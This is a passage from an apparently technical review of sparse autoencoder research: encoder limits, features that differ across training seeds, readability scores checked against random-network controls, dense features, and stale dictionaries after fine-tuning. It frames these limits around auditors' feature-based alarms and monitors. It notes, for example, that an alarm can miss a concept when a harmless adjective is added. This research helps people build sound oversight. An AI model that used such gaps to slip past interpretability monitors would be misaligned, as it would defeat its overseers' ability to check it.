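The study describes most of the error but doesn't cover rare concepts, because a concept that occurs once in ten million tokens has only about a 2% chance of appearing in a sample of 247,000 tokens.

### What a one-step encoder misses

The one-step encoder can miss features even when the dictionary is right. O'Neill and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* for N possible concepts in M dimensions, with at most K present at once, where K ≥ 2 and K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. If the concepts' directions are suitably spread out, compressed sensing theory guarantees that a slower solver can find the correct strengths, but an encoder with one linear step followed by a non-linearity cannot always find them.

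The earlier case of three concepts in a plane, 120 degrees apart, shows why. Suppose the first has strength 0.4, the second 0.2 and the third 0. Each concept subtracts half its strength from the readings of the other two, so the readings are:

- 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 for the first
- 0.2 − 0.2 = 0 for the second
- 0 − 0.2 − 0.1 = −0.3 for the third

After ReLU, the encoder returns (0.3, 0, 0) and misses the second concept. A solver that tries combinations finds (0.4, 0.2, 0), the only exact answer with no negative strengths and at most two concepts. Changing the encoder's weights can fix this case but not every case, because the weights needed to calculate the second concept's strength depend on whether it appears with the first concept or the third. The encoder has only one row of weights for each feature.

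O'Neill and Klindt tested encoders on artificial data with 16 concepts in 8 dimensions, with three concepts present at a time. Encoders with an extra hidden layer predicted the concepts' strengths more accurately than one-step encoders.

In real SAEs, a better solver seems to help only a little. Engels and colleagues replaced the encoders of several Gemma Scope SAEs with gradient pursuit, which selects features step by step, while keeping the same dictionaries and number of active features. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3% to 5% and barely changed its nonlinear part. However, the dictionaries had been trained with one-step encoders, so they may suit those better than gradient pursuit. Even a small gain in explained variance could also mean that gradient pursuit detected many rare concepts that the original encoders missed.

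### When an SAE can recover the true features

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, ask when minimising reconstruction error recovers the true features. They assume that concepts occur independently and that overlapping directions form simple shapes, such as opposite pairs or regular polygons. Their SAE has no offsets or sparsity penalty and uses the same weights in the encoder and decoder. They prove that a dictionary of the true directions gives the lowest possible reconstruction error for this design, but that the feature strengths the SAE computes can still be wrong.

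In one example, the first concept has its own dimension, and the second and third point in opposite directions along another. True strengths of (0.5, 1.0, 0.8) are recovered as (0.5, 0.2, 0), so the second concept, which is the strongest, appears weaker than the first, and the third disappears. Recovery becomes exact only when concepts are so rare that two almost never occur together.

With the three directions in a plane, strengths of (0.7, 0.5, 0.3) produce exactly the same activation as (0.4, 0.2, 0), so the SAE also returns (0.3, 0, 0) for them. No solver could determine from the activation which set of strengths produced it, and neither could the model's later layers. Some of the failures in this theory therefore occur because the activation lacks the necessary information, not because of a limit of the SAE.

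As a remedy, Cui and colleagues give dimensions that mix more concepts less weight in the reconstruction loss, and report more interpretable features. Their proof is less informative about ordinary SAEs, which have offsets, thresholds or penalties that can change the best solution. The proof guarantees a unique solution only when concepts are extremely rare. Otherwise, several dictionaries might reconstruct activations equally well, and chance could determine which one training finds.

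### Changing only the random seed

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two TopK SAEs on the same data in the same order, but with different random seeds, which set the starting weights. Each SAE had 32,768 features and reconstructed the output of one feedforward block in Pythia 160M. They paired the features one to one to maximise average similarity. They counted a feature as shared if its encoder row and decoder direction both had the same partner, each with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

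The two SAEs shared 42% of their features, and SAEs with 131,072 features trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these had clear meanings. One SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but the feature paired with it in another SAE had a similarity to it of 0.10. An auditor relying on the second SAE might not have found that concept.

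Larger dictionaries and more active features reduced the overlap, while longer training increased it. An earlier paper, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), reported that ordinary SAEs learned similar features from different seeds, but SAEs trained only to preserve the model's output did not. Paulo and Belrose point out that earlier studies that found high agreement used smaller dictionaries and ReLU instead of TopK. They also learned that Google had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, so agreement between those SAEs is weak evidence that independent runs would agree.

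Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 features on GPT-2. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 had a feature whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. They call a feature stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the other runs and unstable if it reappears in at most 5%. Most features were close to one extreme or the other. They also tested other designs:

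| SAE type | L0 | Explained variance | Unstable | Stable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 0.833 | 0.3% | 81.0% |
| TopK | 32 | 0.862 | 5.3% | 61.9% |
| TopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.8% | 52.2% |
| TopK | 80 | 0.902 | 11.8% | 49.9% |
| BatchTopK | 64 | 0.892 | 9.7% | 52.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 0.884 | 3.4% | 62.0% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 0.902 | 3.8% | 60.2% |

ReLU SAEs were the most stable but reconstructed activations less accurately. JumpReLU matched the best TopK reconstruction with about a third as many unstable features, though it used more active features per token. Longer training did not eliminate unstable features. In the main TopK setting, their share levelled off at about 8% after 10 billion tokens.

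### Changing the size of the dictionary

Larger dictionaries both split existing features and add new ones. To tell the two apart, Leask and colleagues added features from a larger SAE to a smaller one, one at a time. If adding a feature reduced the reconstruction error, the feature contained information the smaller SAE lacked. If it increased the error, the smaller SAE already covered that information, so the combined SAE counted it twice.

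Leask and colleagues compared SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features and found that 657 features in the larger one had no close counterpart in the smaller, meaning their cosine similarity to every feature there was below 0.7. Adding such features to the smaller SAE tended to reduce its error. One of them fired on "make sure". Where it fired, the smaller SAE's mean squared error rose from 2.70 to 3.29, about twice the larger SAE's rise. At least part of the smaller SAE's error in this comparison therefore came from content it was missing.

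Some features in larger SAEs resembled several features in a smaller one, which suggests that training had merged them. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features can describe any coloured shape with two features, one for its colour and one for its shape. A dictionary with nine features can describe it with just one, such as "blue square". The sparsity penalty favours the nine-feature dictionary, even though it has no separate feature for blue or square.

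To look for merged features, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction. It broke a feature for Albert Einstein into parts that included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature out of five options 73% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.

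The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so the Einstein feature may also contain something specific to Einstein. Even so, Leask and colleagues conclude that no single dictionary size gives a complete set of indivisible features, and they recommend trying several sizes for each task. An auditor looking for a concept may find that a small dictionary lacks it or that a large one contains it only in combination with others.

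### Adding an adjective

In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) tested whether features combine like items in a list. If so, describing a shovel as yellow would add features for yellow and leave the shovel features active. The researchers used 200 nouns or noun phrases in sentences such as "This is a shovel", added up to five compatible adjectives before the noun, and recorded which features still fired on the noun.

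Typically, 20% to 60% of the original features stopped firing. More features were lost as the number of adjectives increased, and often in deeper layers. Bolik and colleagues found broadly similar patterns in models with 270 million to 27 billion weights. But in an artificial test with known directions, sufficiently wide SAEs mostly kept the original features when another concept was added.

Feature absorption could explain some of the losses, since a specific feature for yellow shovels might replace a general one. But Matryoshka SAEs, which are designed to reduce absorption, showed similar losses. The researchers also think that interference between overlapping directions is too weak to explain all the losses. In the middle layers of one small model, about 60% of the lost features had been active in an earlier layer. Most of those features had readings near zero on the noun, not strongly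 negative ones.

The model may have changed its representation of the noun, in which case the SAE could be accurately reflecting the change. The test also counts a feature as lost if its activation drops just below the firing threshold. Either way, an alarm set on one feature could fail when somebody adds a harmless adjective. An auditor should test alarms on reworded examples as well as on the phrase that first revealed the feature.

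### A larger stock of real features, or products of training

Runs may differ because a model has far more real features than one dictionary can hold, and each run finds a different selection. The novel features that Leask and colleagues found in larger SAEs support this interpretation, as do the interpretable features that appeared in only one of the nine Pythia SAEs.

However, the selection cannot be evenly random. If every feature had the same 42% chance of reappearing in another run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other SAEs, not 35%. Both figures fit a rough model in which every run finds the same 12,000 or so features and fills the rest of its dictionary with a random selection from about 290,000 others. Under this model, training more SAEs would gradually reveal all the features. But Paulo and Belrose found that a curve levelling off above zero fitted their data better,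 which would mean that some features never reappear. With only nine runs, they could not establish this firmly.

Alternatively, some features may be products of training, with different runs dividing the same region of activation space in different ways. Gerasimov and colleagues found support for this. Individual unstable features differed between runs, but the directions that best summarised them in one run also summarised those in other runs well. This shared region is broad, with an effective dimension of roughly 450 to 500 out of 768, so the similarity does not show that the region contains just a few underlying concepts.

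One experiment reproduced the instability of SAE features across training runs using 100 artificial concepts in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of the concepts lying in a single plane. SAEs found the other 80 in nearly every run, but features for those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The concepts were all real, so a feature can be unstable even when it represents something. The SAE may have found the right region without finding the individual concepts in it.

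In the GPT-2 SAEs, removing four times as many unstable features as stable ones did less damage to both reconstruction and next-token prediction, even though the unstable features fired more often in total. Descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable ones. SAEs trained on a GPT-2 with random weights had far fewer stable features, which suggests that stability partly reflects what a model has learned.

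Both explanations can be true, but they have different practical consequences. If each run samples from a larger stock of features, an auditor can cover more of them by combining dictionaries. If runs divide the same region differently, combining dictionaries mostly adds alternative descriptions of the same content, and a probe for the whole region may work better than monitoring one feature.

Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several SAE training runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE of the original size with the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary SAE and had more stable features. For safety work, however, keeping the most reproducible features could discard some of the rare concepts an auditor is looking for, because unstable features fired less than half as often as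 stable ones on average.

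## Scoring how readable features are, with controls

A feature can be alive, and even reappear in every training run, without anyone knowing what it detects. The measured share of live features that people can interpret depends on the test and the pass mark. Most estimates come from automated tests, in which a language model uses a written description of a feature to predict where it fires.

### From activating texts to a score

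Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, score 1,000 live features from each SAE in four steps:

1. Run 2 million tokens of text through the language model and the SAE, and collect passages on which the feature fires. Some have the strongest activations, and others are a random sample weighted toward stronger ones.
2. Highlight the tokens on which the feature fires, and have GPT-4o-mini write a description of what they have in common.
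3. Assemble a test of 14 passages without highlighting: 10 random ones, 2 with the strongest activations and 2 from the weighted sample.
4. Give GPT-4o-mini the description and the shuffled passages, and ask which ones make the feature fire. The score is the share of passages it gets right.

If the feature fires on none of the 10 random passages, a judge that always answered "no" would score 10/14, or 71%. A score of 80% is therefore only about 30% of the way from this baseline to a perfect score.

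The mix of passages also matters when comparing studies. Suppose a description lets the judge recognise half the passages on which a feature fires, with no false alarms. The judge would score 12/14, or 86%, on this test, but only 75% on a test with equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages.

Random passages rarely include exceptions to a feature's description. Few random passages are phishing emails, for example, so a fraud feature that misses phishing because of absorption could still score well. Karvonen and colleagues found that scores generally rose with dictionary size, even though absorption got worse in most designs.

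Other studies use variants of this test. In detection, the judge decides which passages the feature fires on, much as in SAEBench. In fuzzing, the judge sees passages with some tokens marked and decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. In simulation, the judge predicts the feature's strength on every token, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and real strengths.

### How many features pass

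Paulo and Belrose ran detection on every feature in two of their 32,768-feature SAEs, using 100 passages on which each feature fired and 100 on which it did not. The average score was 0.72, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. The share of features that count as readable falls from three-quarters to a quarter when the pass mark rises from 0.62 to 0.8.

Korznikov and colleagues report a much higher average of 0.90 for 200 randomly chosen live features of an SAE on Gemma 2 2B. Their test also used equal numbers of firing and non-firing passages. However, the two studies used different language models and SAE designs, so comparing their scores does not show whether the model or the SAE design made the features more readable.

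Human ratings are rarer than automated scores. Lieberum and colleagues describe a study in which people rated features from 131,072-feature SAEs on three layers of Gemma 2 9B. Neither the human ratings nor the simulation scores differed much between JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs.

Automated judges seem to agree fairly well with people. In a user study for *C²R* (2026), which proposes a training method to reduce absorption, GPT-5-mini matched human answers 97.3% of the time, with a correlation of 0.74. The correlation is probably the better guide, because a match rate can be high when most answers are the same. A correlation of 0.74 means that almost half of the variation in one set of ratings is not explained by the other.

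A readable feature may also score low because its description is bad. To separate bad descriptions from unreadable features, Paulo and Belrose (2025) developed tests that don't use a written description and compared the results with human evaluations in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*.

Scores for individual features are less reliable than averages. With 14 passages, a feature whose true accuracy is 80% has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) measured how much scores change when researchers vary the text collection, the random draw of examples, the model that writes descriptions or the wording. It used about 250 features per experiment from SAEs on two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B.

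Average detection scores on Pythia varied only from 0.655 to 0.688 across four text collections. But when only the random draw of examples changed, stable differences between features accounted for just 18% of the variation in detection scores on Pythia and 7% on Apertus. The ten highest-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as expected by chance.

Together, these choices affected scores more than the SAE design did. For simulation on Pythia, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance in scores and the design for less than 7%. Detection was the most stable test overall, while fuzzing was unreliable even when only the wording of the description changed. Someone choosing a feature for an alarm should therefore test that feature on many more passages than a benchmark uses.

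### Strong and weak activations

A description based only on a feature's strongest activations can fail on its weaker ones. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* compared ways of choosing the examples used to describe features of an SAE on Gemma 2 9B. Descriptions scored significantly better when the examples came from the whole range of activations than when they came only from the strongest.

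*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) describes a feature that activates when "board" is likely to come next because it followed the current word earlier in the text. For instance, after a passage containing "chalkboard", the feature activates on a later "chalk". Strong activations matched this description closely, but many weaker ones were false positives.

Some of these were looser versions that the researchers' automatic check for the pattern had missed. Others may come from interference between overlapping directions. Most of the feature's total activation still came from genuine cases of the pattern.

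An auditor could reduce false alarms by setting the alarm to respond only to strong activations. But the alarm would then fail to flag cases where the concept is weakly present, and a score based on strong examples does not measure how many it would miss.

### Whether the judge needs the description

A judge could also score well by exploiting a pattern in how the test was built. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found such a pattern in fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features. The tests cut each firing passage to 17 tokens around the strongest activation, so the middle token was almost always marked, whereas it was almost never marked in non-firing passages.

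For 500 random GPT-2 features, a rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked scored 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language-model judges. Each score is the average of the accuracy on firing passages and the accuracy on non-firing passages. The website had not stored the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in non-firing passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 0.880.

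Chen also derives the highest score that any rule can reach from the marks alone:

maximum score = ½ × (1 + TV)

The total variation distance (TV) measures how much the distribution of mark patterns differs between firing and non-firing passages. If the distributions are the same, TV is 0 and a rule that uses only the marks and ignores the words can't score above 0.5. If the patterns never overlap, TV is 1 and such a rule can score perfectly.

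The language-model judges probably did not rely on the shortcut. Each judge had 16 test items where the shortcut gave the wrong answer, and the judges rarely followed it. SAEBench's passages have no marks, so the shortcut cannot be used on them.

Giving the judge another feature's description is a more direct check. Chen did this with simulation on passages cut at random points, so that position gave no clue to where a feature fired. Across 49 features, one commercial model's predictions correlated with the real activations at an average of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contained information about when features fire, although they left most of the variation unpredicted.

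### SAEs on untrained models

Even an accurate description does not show that the language model learned the concept during training. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on models with random weights. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights and compared five versions:

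- **Trained:** the ordinary model.
- **Before training:** the model with its original random starting weights.
- **Fully randomised:** every weight matrix replaced with random numbers that have the same mean and variance as the trained matrix.
- **Randomised except embeddings:** the same, but with the trained vectors that represent each token at the model's input and output left in place.
- **Noise control:** the trained model, but with a new random input vector every time a token appears, so the same word has no consistent representation.

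They trained TopK SAEs on 100 million tokens and scored 100 random features from each with fuzzing. Llama 3.1 70B wrote the feature descriptions and acted as judge. The score was the probability that the judge ranks a correctly marked passage above an incorrectly marked one, so random guessing scores 0.5.

On the largest model, scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped across layers, while the noise control scored close to chance. On the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. Bricken and colleagues had similarly found that automated scores clearly separated trained from random one-layer models. So the overlap is common in larger models but not universal.

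The noise control also makes it unlikely that the judge was using the position of the marks, because the control should then have scored well too.

A random network can produce readable features because it still processes the same word in similar ways each time. Suppose an input vector is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, where z lists the strengths and the columns of D are the directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives Wx = (WD)z, which changes the directions but keeps the same strengths, so an SAE may still be able to recover those strengths. In small artificial experiments, Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs look sparser. They leave open which effect matters more in transformers.

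The features did differ in a way the scores missed. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each feature's activation was spread over different tokens, using entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is token i's share of the feature's total activation in the examples that activate it most. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, while one that fires equally on eight has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in deeper layers, which suggests more abstract features. In randomised models, entropy was generally lower and did not rise in this way, because many features detected only one or a few words.

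These results show that a high average score does not prove an SAE has found something the model learned. They do not show that the descriptions are wrong, or that SAEs on trained models find nothing more than SAEs on random models. Heap and colleagues explicitly reject the second conclusion. A feature that fires on the word "bomb" can be readable even in a random model. A monitor could get the same information from a keyword search, so an SAE is more useful if its features also depend on context.

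As a different control, Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and restricted the SAE. In one version, each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction. This SAE's features scored 0.88 on average, against 0.90 for the ordinary SAE. The control is weaker than it sounds, because a similarity of 0.8 lets training determine up to 36% of a direction's squared length, and the encoder was not restricted.

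When Korznikov and colleagues fixed the encoder's directions at random values instead, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7. Readability therefore seems to depend heavily on learning when each feature should fire. They present their results as a criticism of the scores, not of SAEs.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should routinely make such comparisons. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which, under a standard analysis, a dead salmon appeared to respond to photographs of people. The paper proposes running each interpretability method on randomised versions of the same network and using the results as a statistical baseline. For example, if training made no difference, a trained model would have a 1 in 20 chance of scoring higher than all of 19 randomised copies.

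A baseline that randomises the whole model tests whether a result depends on training at all. Randomising only one block of layers narrows the test to that block.

Outperforming a random network is still a weak test of an explanation, according to the paper, because several incompatible explanations may fit the same trained model equally well. For example, SAEs trained from different random seeds often learn different features. A baseline can rule out some false discoveries, but it cannot identify which remaining explanation is right.

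### Features that fire on more than a tenth of tokens

Some live features fire so often that the passages they fire on seem to have nothing in common. Researchers call a feature dense if it fires on more than 10% of tokens, and some have tried to remove dense features by adding a penalty during training. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) tested whether these features are a by-product of training.

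In one experiment, researchers took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma 2 2B, removed the part of each activation that lay along the directions of the SAE's dense features, and trained a new SAE on what remained. The new SAE had almost no dense features. When they instead removed the directions of an equal number of ordinary features, many dense features still appeared. Training for longer did not reduce the number of dense features. Dense features therefore seem to come from the language model's activations, though this does not show that each one has a clear meaning.

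Many dense features come in pairs that point in opposite directions. Since a feature's strength cannot be negative, an SAE needs two features to represent a quantity that can go either way. Sun and colleagues measured this by comparing feature i with every other feature j:

sᵢ = max over j of [cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) × cos(dᵢ, dⱼ)]

Here e is a feature's encoder row and d is its decoder direction. For an exactly opposite pair, both cosines are −1, so the score is 1. Most features that fired on over 30% of tokens scored above 0.9.

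Sun and colleagues then looked for what the features do and identified six groups:

| What the feature tracks | How the researchers identified it | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| Position in a sentence, paragraph or text | Correlation with the distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start | Sentence and paragraph position before layer 10; text position throughout |
| The current topic | Adding the feature's direction moves the output toward one of the topics in the text | Middle layers |
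| Parts of the activation with little direct effect on the next token | Alignment with directions that the output layer mostly ignores | Layer 25, the SAE examined for this group |
| The next token's first letter | At least 90% of the 100 tokens it most promotes or suppresses share a first letter | Final layer |
| Words that carry meaning | It fires mostly on nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Mainly early layers |
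| The activations' main direction of variation | Similarity to that direction | One pair in each layer |

Features that track the current topic do not have a fixed meaning. One pair of features seemed to switch between facts about a casino and the search for a buyer in one text, and between healthcare and a press conference in another. When Sun and colleagues amplified such features, a language model usually recognised the resulting topic if it saw examples from the same text. With examples from other texts, it found 53% to 80% of cases unclear, so no single label would work for an alarm on such a feature.

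Placing a feature in a group does not always explain it. Features aligned with directions that the output layer mostly ignores made up 40% of the dense features in layer 25. Removing some of them changed how uncertain the model was about the next token, but removing others had little effect. The pair of features along the main direction of variation was also hard to interpret. The researchers explained less than half of the dense features.

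Dense features make up a larger share of the features active on a typical token than of the dictionary. The 21 features for the next token's first letter made up 20% of the dense features in layer 25, which implies about 105 dense features in total, or 0.6% of the dictionary. Each fires on at least a tenth of tokens, so on average more than ten are active per token.

### Three reasons a feature may be unreadable

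If a feature still scores poorly with a better description and more test passages, it may be a fault of training. It might reflect the autoencoder's random starting weights more than anything in the language model. If the feature disappears after longer training or with another seed, that would be evidence of such a fault, although a feature that represents something real can also fail to reappear. Better training might remove the fault.

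Other features have a real function that is hard to put into words. A feature that helps control the model's uncertainty may fire on passages that look unrelated but share an effect on the output. A judge that sees only the passages is likely to give such a feature a low score. Researchers can find its function by removing the feature and measuring what changes, or by comparing how strongly it fires with quantities such as position in the text.

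A feature can also mix several concepts. The passages that activate it may then fall into groups that each make sense separately, and a larger dictionary might give each group its own feature. Sun and colleagues suspect that some dense features are noisy mixtures of rarer ones, but they can't reliably distinguish these from features that represent one frequent signal.

All three causes can make a readability score low, so a low score alone does not justify dismissing a feature as noise.

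### Whether readable features are more useful

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, tested whether more readable SAEs are better for steering, which means adding a feature's direction to the activations to change what a model writes. They trained 90 SAEs with about 16,000 features each, covering three language models, five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity. They measured readability with SAEBench's automated test. For steering, a language model rated whether the output expressed the intended concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. The combined score ranged from 0 to 2 and was 0 if any rating was 0.

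Across all 90 SAEs, the rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between readability and steering was 0.30, so, ignoring ties, the more readable of two SAEs was also better at steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The relationship was strongest at an L0 of about 50, where τ was 0.54. At an L0 of about 520, τ was −0.22, although that estimate could easily be due to chance. Gated SAEs also showed a negative relationship, unlike the other four designs.

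Wang and colleagues then selected the features that, when amplified, most changed the model's confidence in its next token. This more than doubled the average steering score on each model, for example from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma 2 2B. An SAE's readability did not predict how much it gained from this selection (τ = −0.07). They conclude that readability is at best irrelevant for the features that steer most effectively.

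That conclusion goes further than the measurement supports, because the study compares readability with the percentage gain from selection, not with the final steering score. Suppose selection raises a readable SAE's score from 0.20 to 0.40 and a less readable one's from 0.10 to 0.30. The readable SAE still steers better, but its gain is 100% and the other's is 200%. The study also compares average scores for whole SAEs, so it does not show whether the readable features within one SAE steer better than the unreadable ones. It is also weak evidence about monitoring, where an auditor needs to know what a feature detects even if amplifying it has no effect on the output.

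## Frozen dictionaries tested on fine-tuned models

Training and labelling a new dictionary each time developers fine-tune a model takes compute, so an auditor would prefer to keep using the old one. Whether it is still valid depends on three separate questions:

- Can it still reconstruct the activations? Researchers measure this with FVU, or by inserting the reconstruction into the model and recording how much the loss rises.
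- Do the same features fire? Researchers run both versions of the model on the same text and compare the active features.
- Do the features still mean the same thing? This takes a further test on the fine-tuned model, such as checking whether each old description still predicts where its feature fires.

Some studies of frozen dictionaries seem to contradict each other because they answer different questions.

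### The first tests on Mistral, Qwen and Gemma

In early tests in 2024, SAEs trained on the base versions of Mistral-7B and Qwen 1.5 0.5B also reconstructed activations from the chat versions well. The Mistral chat model predicted text about as well with the base model's SAE inserted as with an SAE trained on the chat model itself. The tests excluded fewer than 1% of activations, which had unusually large norms and which the SAEs reconstructed badly. The approach failed on the original Gemma 2B, whose base and chat versions have unusually different weights.

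*Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* extended these tests to models fine-tuned for one skill. The researchers applied base-model SAEs to a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems and a version of Gemma 2B trained on Python code. They ran the tests on the text used to train the SAEs.

| Measure | Mistral-7B, mathematics | Gemma 2B, code |
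|---|---|---|
| Average cosine similarity of activations before and after fine-tuning | 0.96 | 0.67 |
| Variance explained, before and after | 0.68, 0.58 | 0.97, −10.27 |
| Rise in loss from inserting the SAE, before and after | 0.15, 0.16 | 0.51, 4.21 |
| Average correlation of a feature's activations before and after | 0.96 | 0.39 |

The Mistral SAE reconstructed somewhat less of the variance after fine-tuning, but its features fired much as before. The Gemma SAE collapsed, with a variance explained of −10.27 (an FVU of 11.27), so its squared error was more than eleven times the variance of the activations. This does not show that learning to code caused the collapse, because the coding model came from the Gemma chat model and so had been fine-tuned twice.

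Even in the Gemma SAE, about a tenth of the roughly 1,000 sampled features had a correlation above 0.8. Some features may therefore have kept firing on the same text even though the dictionary as a whole no longer worked, but the researchers could not rule out noise.

### Reconstruction on chat models

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues ran a broader test in *Feature Drift* (2026), using six models with 2 to 9 billion weights from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. They trained SAEs at three depths in each base model, each on 2 billion tokens of web text. Each SAE had 65,536 features, with 100 active per token.

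A chat model has different weights from its base model and also processes different text. Galichin and colleagues measured the two effects separately. Switching from web text to chat text on the base model raised FVU by about 5 percentage points. Replacing the base model with the chat model added another 2 to 3, so most of the loss in quality came from unfamiliar text rather than fine-tuning.

SAEs trained directly on the chat models had an FVU about 9 points lower than the transferred SAEs, despite training on only a quarter as many tokens. On Qwen2.5, the base SAEs lost very little quality in any setting. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make chat text more similar to what the base model was trained on.

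A small drop in cosine similarity can mean a larger relative increase in error. *Taming CoT Obfuscation in VLMs* (2026) applied SAEs from the start of a vision-language model's further training to its activations 200 steps later. The cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions fell from 0.987 to 0.971 on one dataset and from 0.984 to 0.968 on another. The paper fairly describes this as high reconstruction quality, but the error on the first dataset roughly doubled. The share of an activation's squared length that is perpendicular to its reconstruction, 1 − cos², rose from 2.6% to 5.7%.

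Much larger failures occur too. *Sparse Autoencoders enable Robust and Interpretable Fine-tuning of CLIP models* trains an SAE with 2,048 features on the output of CLIP's image encoder, fine-tunes CLIP to classify photographs with ten passes over ImageNet, and then applies the old SAE to the fine-tuned model. The paper also tries averaging the weights of the original and fine-tuned models, and adding a penalty during fine-tuning on the squared change in the encoder's output.

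| Version of CLIP | Similarity of geometry (CKA) | FVU | Feature overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.40 | 1.28 | 0.19 |
| Averaged weights | 0.83 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Penalty on change | 1.00 | 0.23 | 0.67 |

After ordinary fine-tuning, the SAE's fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) was above 1, meaning that it reconstructed activations worse than a constant guess of their mean. The paper instead describes an FVU above 1 as worse than returning zeros. If the mean is three times as long as the typical variation around it, returning zeros gives an FVU of 10, and an SAE that scores 1.28 still reconstructs most of each activation's squared length. A shift in the mean alone could therefore push FVU above 1.

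A shift in the mean cannot explain all of the damage, because CKA also fell sharply. CKA compares how images are arranged relative to each other and ignores the mean, the overall scale and any rotation. The model did not need to change this much to learn the task, since the version with the penalty classified 82.8% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 81.3% after ordinary fine-tuning.

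### Why an old dictionary becomes stale

Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, analyse a simplified case to explain when fine-tuning harms reconstruction. They replace the SAE with a linear autoencoder, which keeps the k directions along which activations vary most and discards the rest. The cost of a stale dictionary is the difference between two errors on the new model's activations:

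staleness = error of the old k directions − error of the best k directions for the new model

This cannot be negative, and how large it gets depends on how far the best directions have turned. Let s be the sum of the squared sines of the angles between the old and new sets of directions. Let λ₁ be the variance of the new activations along their most variable direction, λ₂ along the next, and so on down to λₙ. Then:

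(λₖ − λₖ₊₁) × s ≤ staleness ≤ (λ₁ − λₙ) × s

In two dimensions with k = 1, the two limits are equal. Suppose activations have a variance of 4 along one direction and 1 along the other. An autoencoder that keeps only the first direction loses 1 of the total variance of 5, so its FVU is 0.20. If fine-tuning rotates both directions by 30 degrees, the squared sine is 0.25 and staleness is (4 − 1) × 0.25 = 0.75. The frozen autoencoder now loses 1.75, and its FVU rises to 0.35. At 90 degrees, FVU would be 0.80.

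FVU can also rise when a dictionary is not stale. If the variance grew by 1 in both directions, to 5 and 2, the best direction would not change, but FVU would rise from 0.20 to 2/7, or about 0.29, even for a newly trained autoencoder. Isolating staleness therefore requires comparing the frozen dictionary with one adapted to the new model.

The formulas are for a linear autoencoder, which has no sparsity, so they cannot predict an SAE's exact error. They do explain why reconstruction error can differ so much between two fine-tuned models. Changes in how strongly a model uses its existing directions add little error, while a rotation of those directions can ruin reconstruction.

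### Which features fire

The CLIP results show that good reconstruction does not guarantee that the same features fire. With the penalty on change, FVU was almost the same as for the original model, but feature overlap was only 0.67. Overlap is the number of features that fire in both versions divided by the number that fire in either. Sixteen features fire on each image, so about 13 of the 16 are the same and three are new.

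By the same calculation, the overlap of 0.19 after ordinary fine-tuning means that about 5 of the 16 features on a typical image stayed the same and about 11, or 69%, were replaced. The paper overstates this result by describing it as erasing about 80% of semantic concepts. The measure also does not show that any concept disappeared. A feature that stops firing on one image may still fire on others, and the model may still represent the concept along a direction that the old SAE cannot detect.

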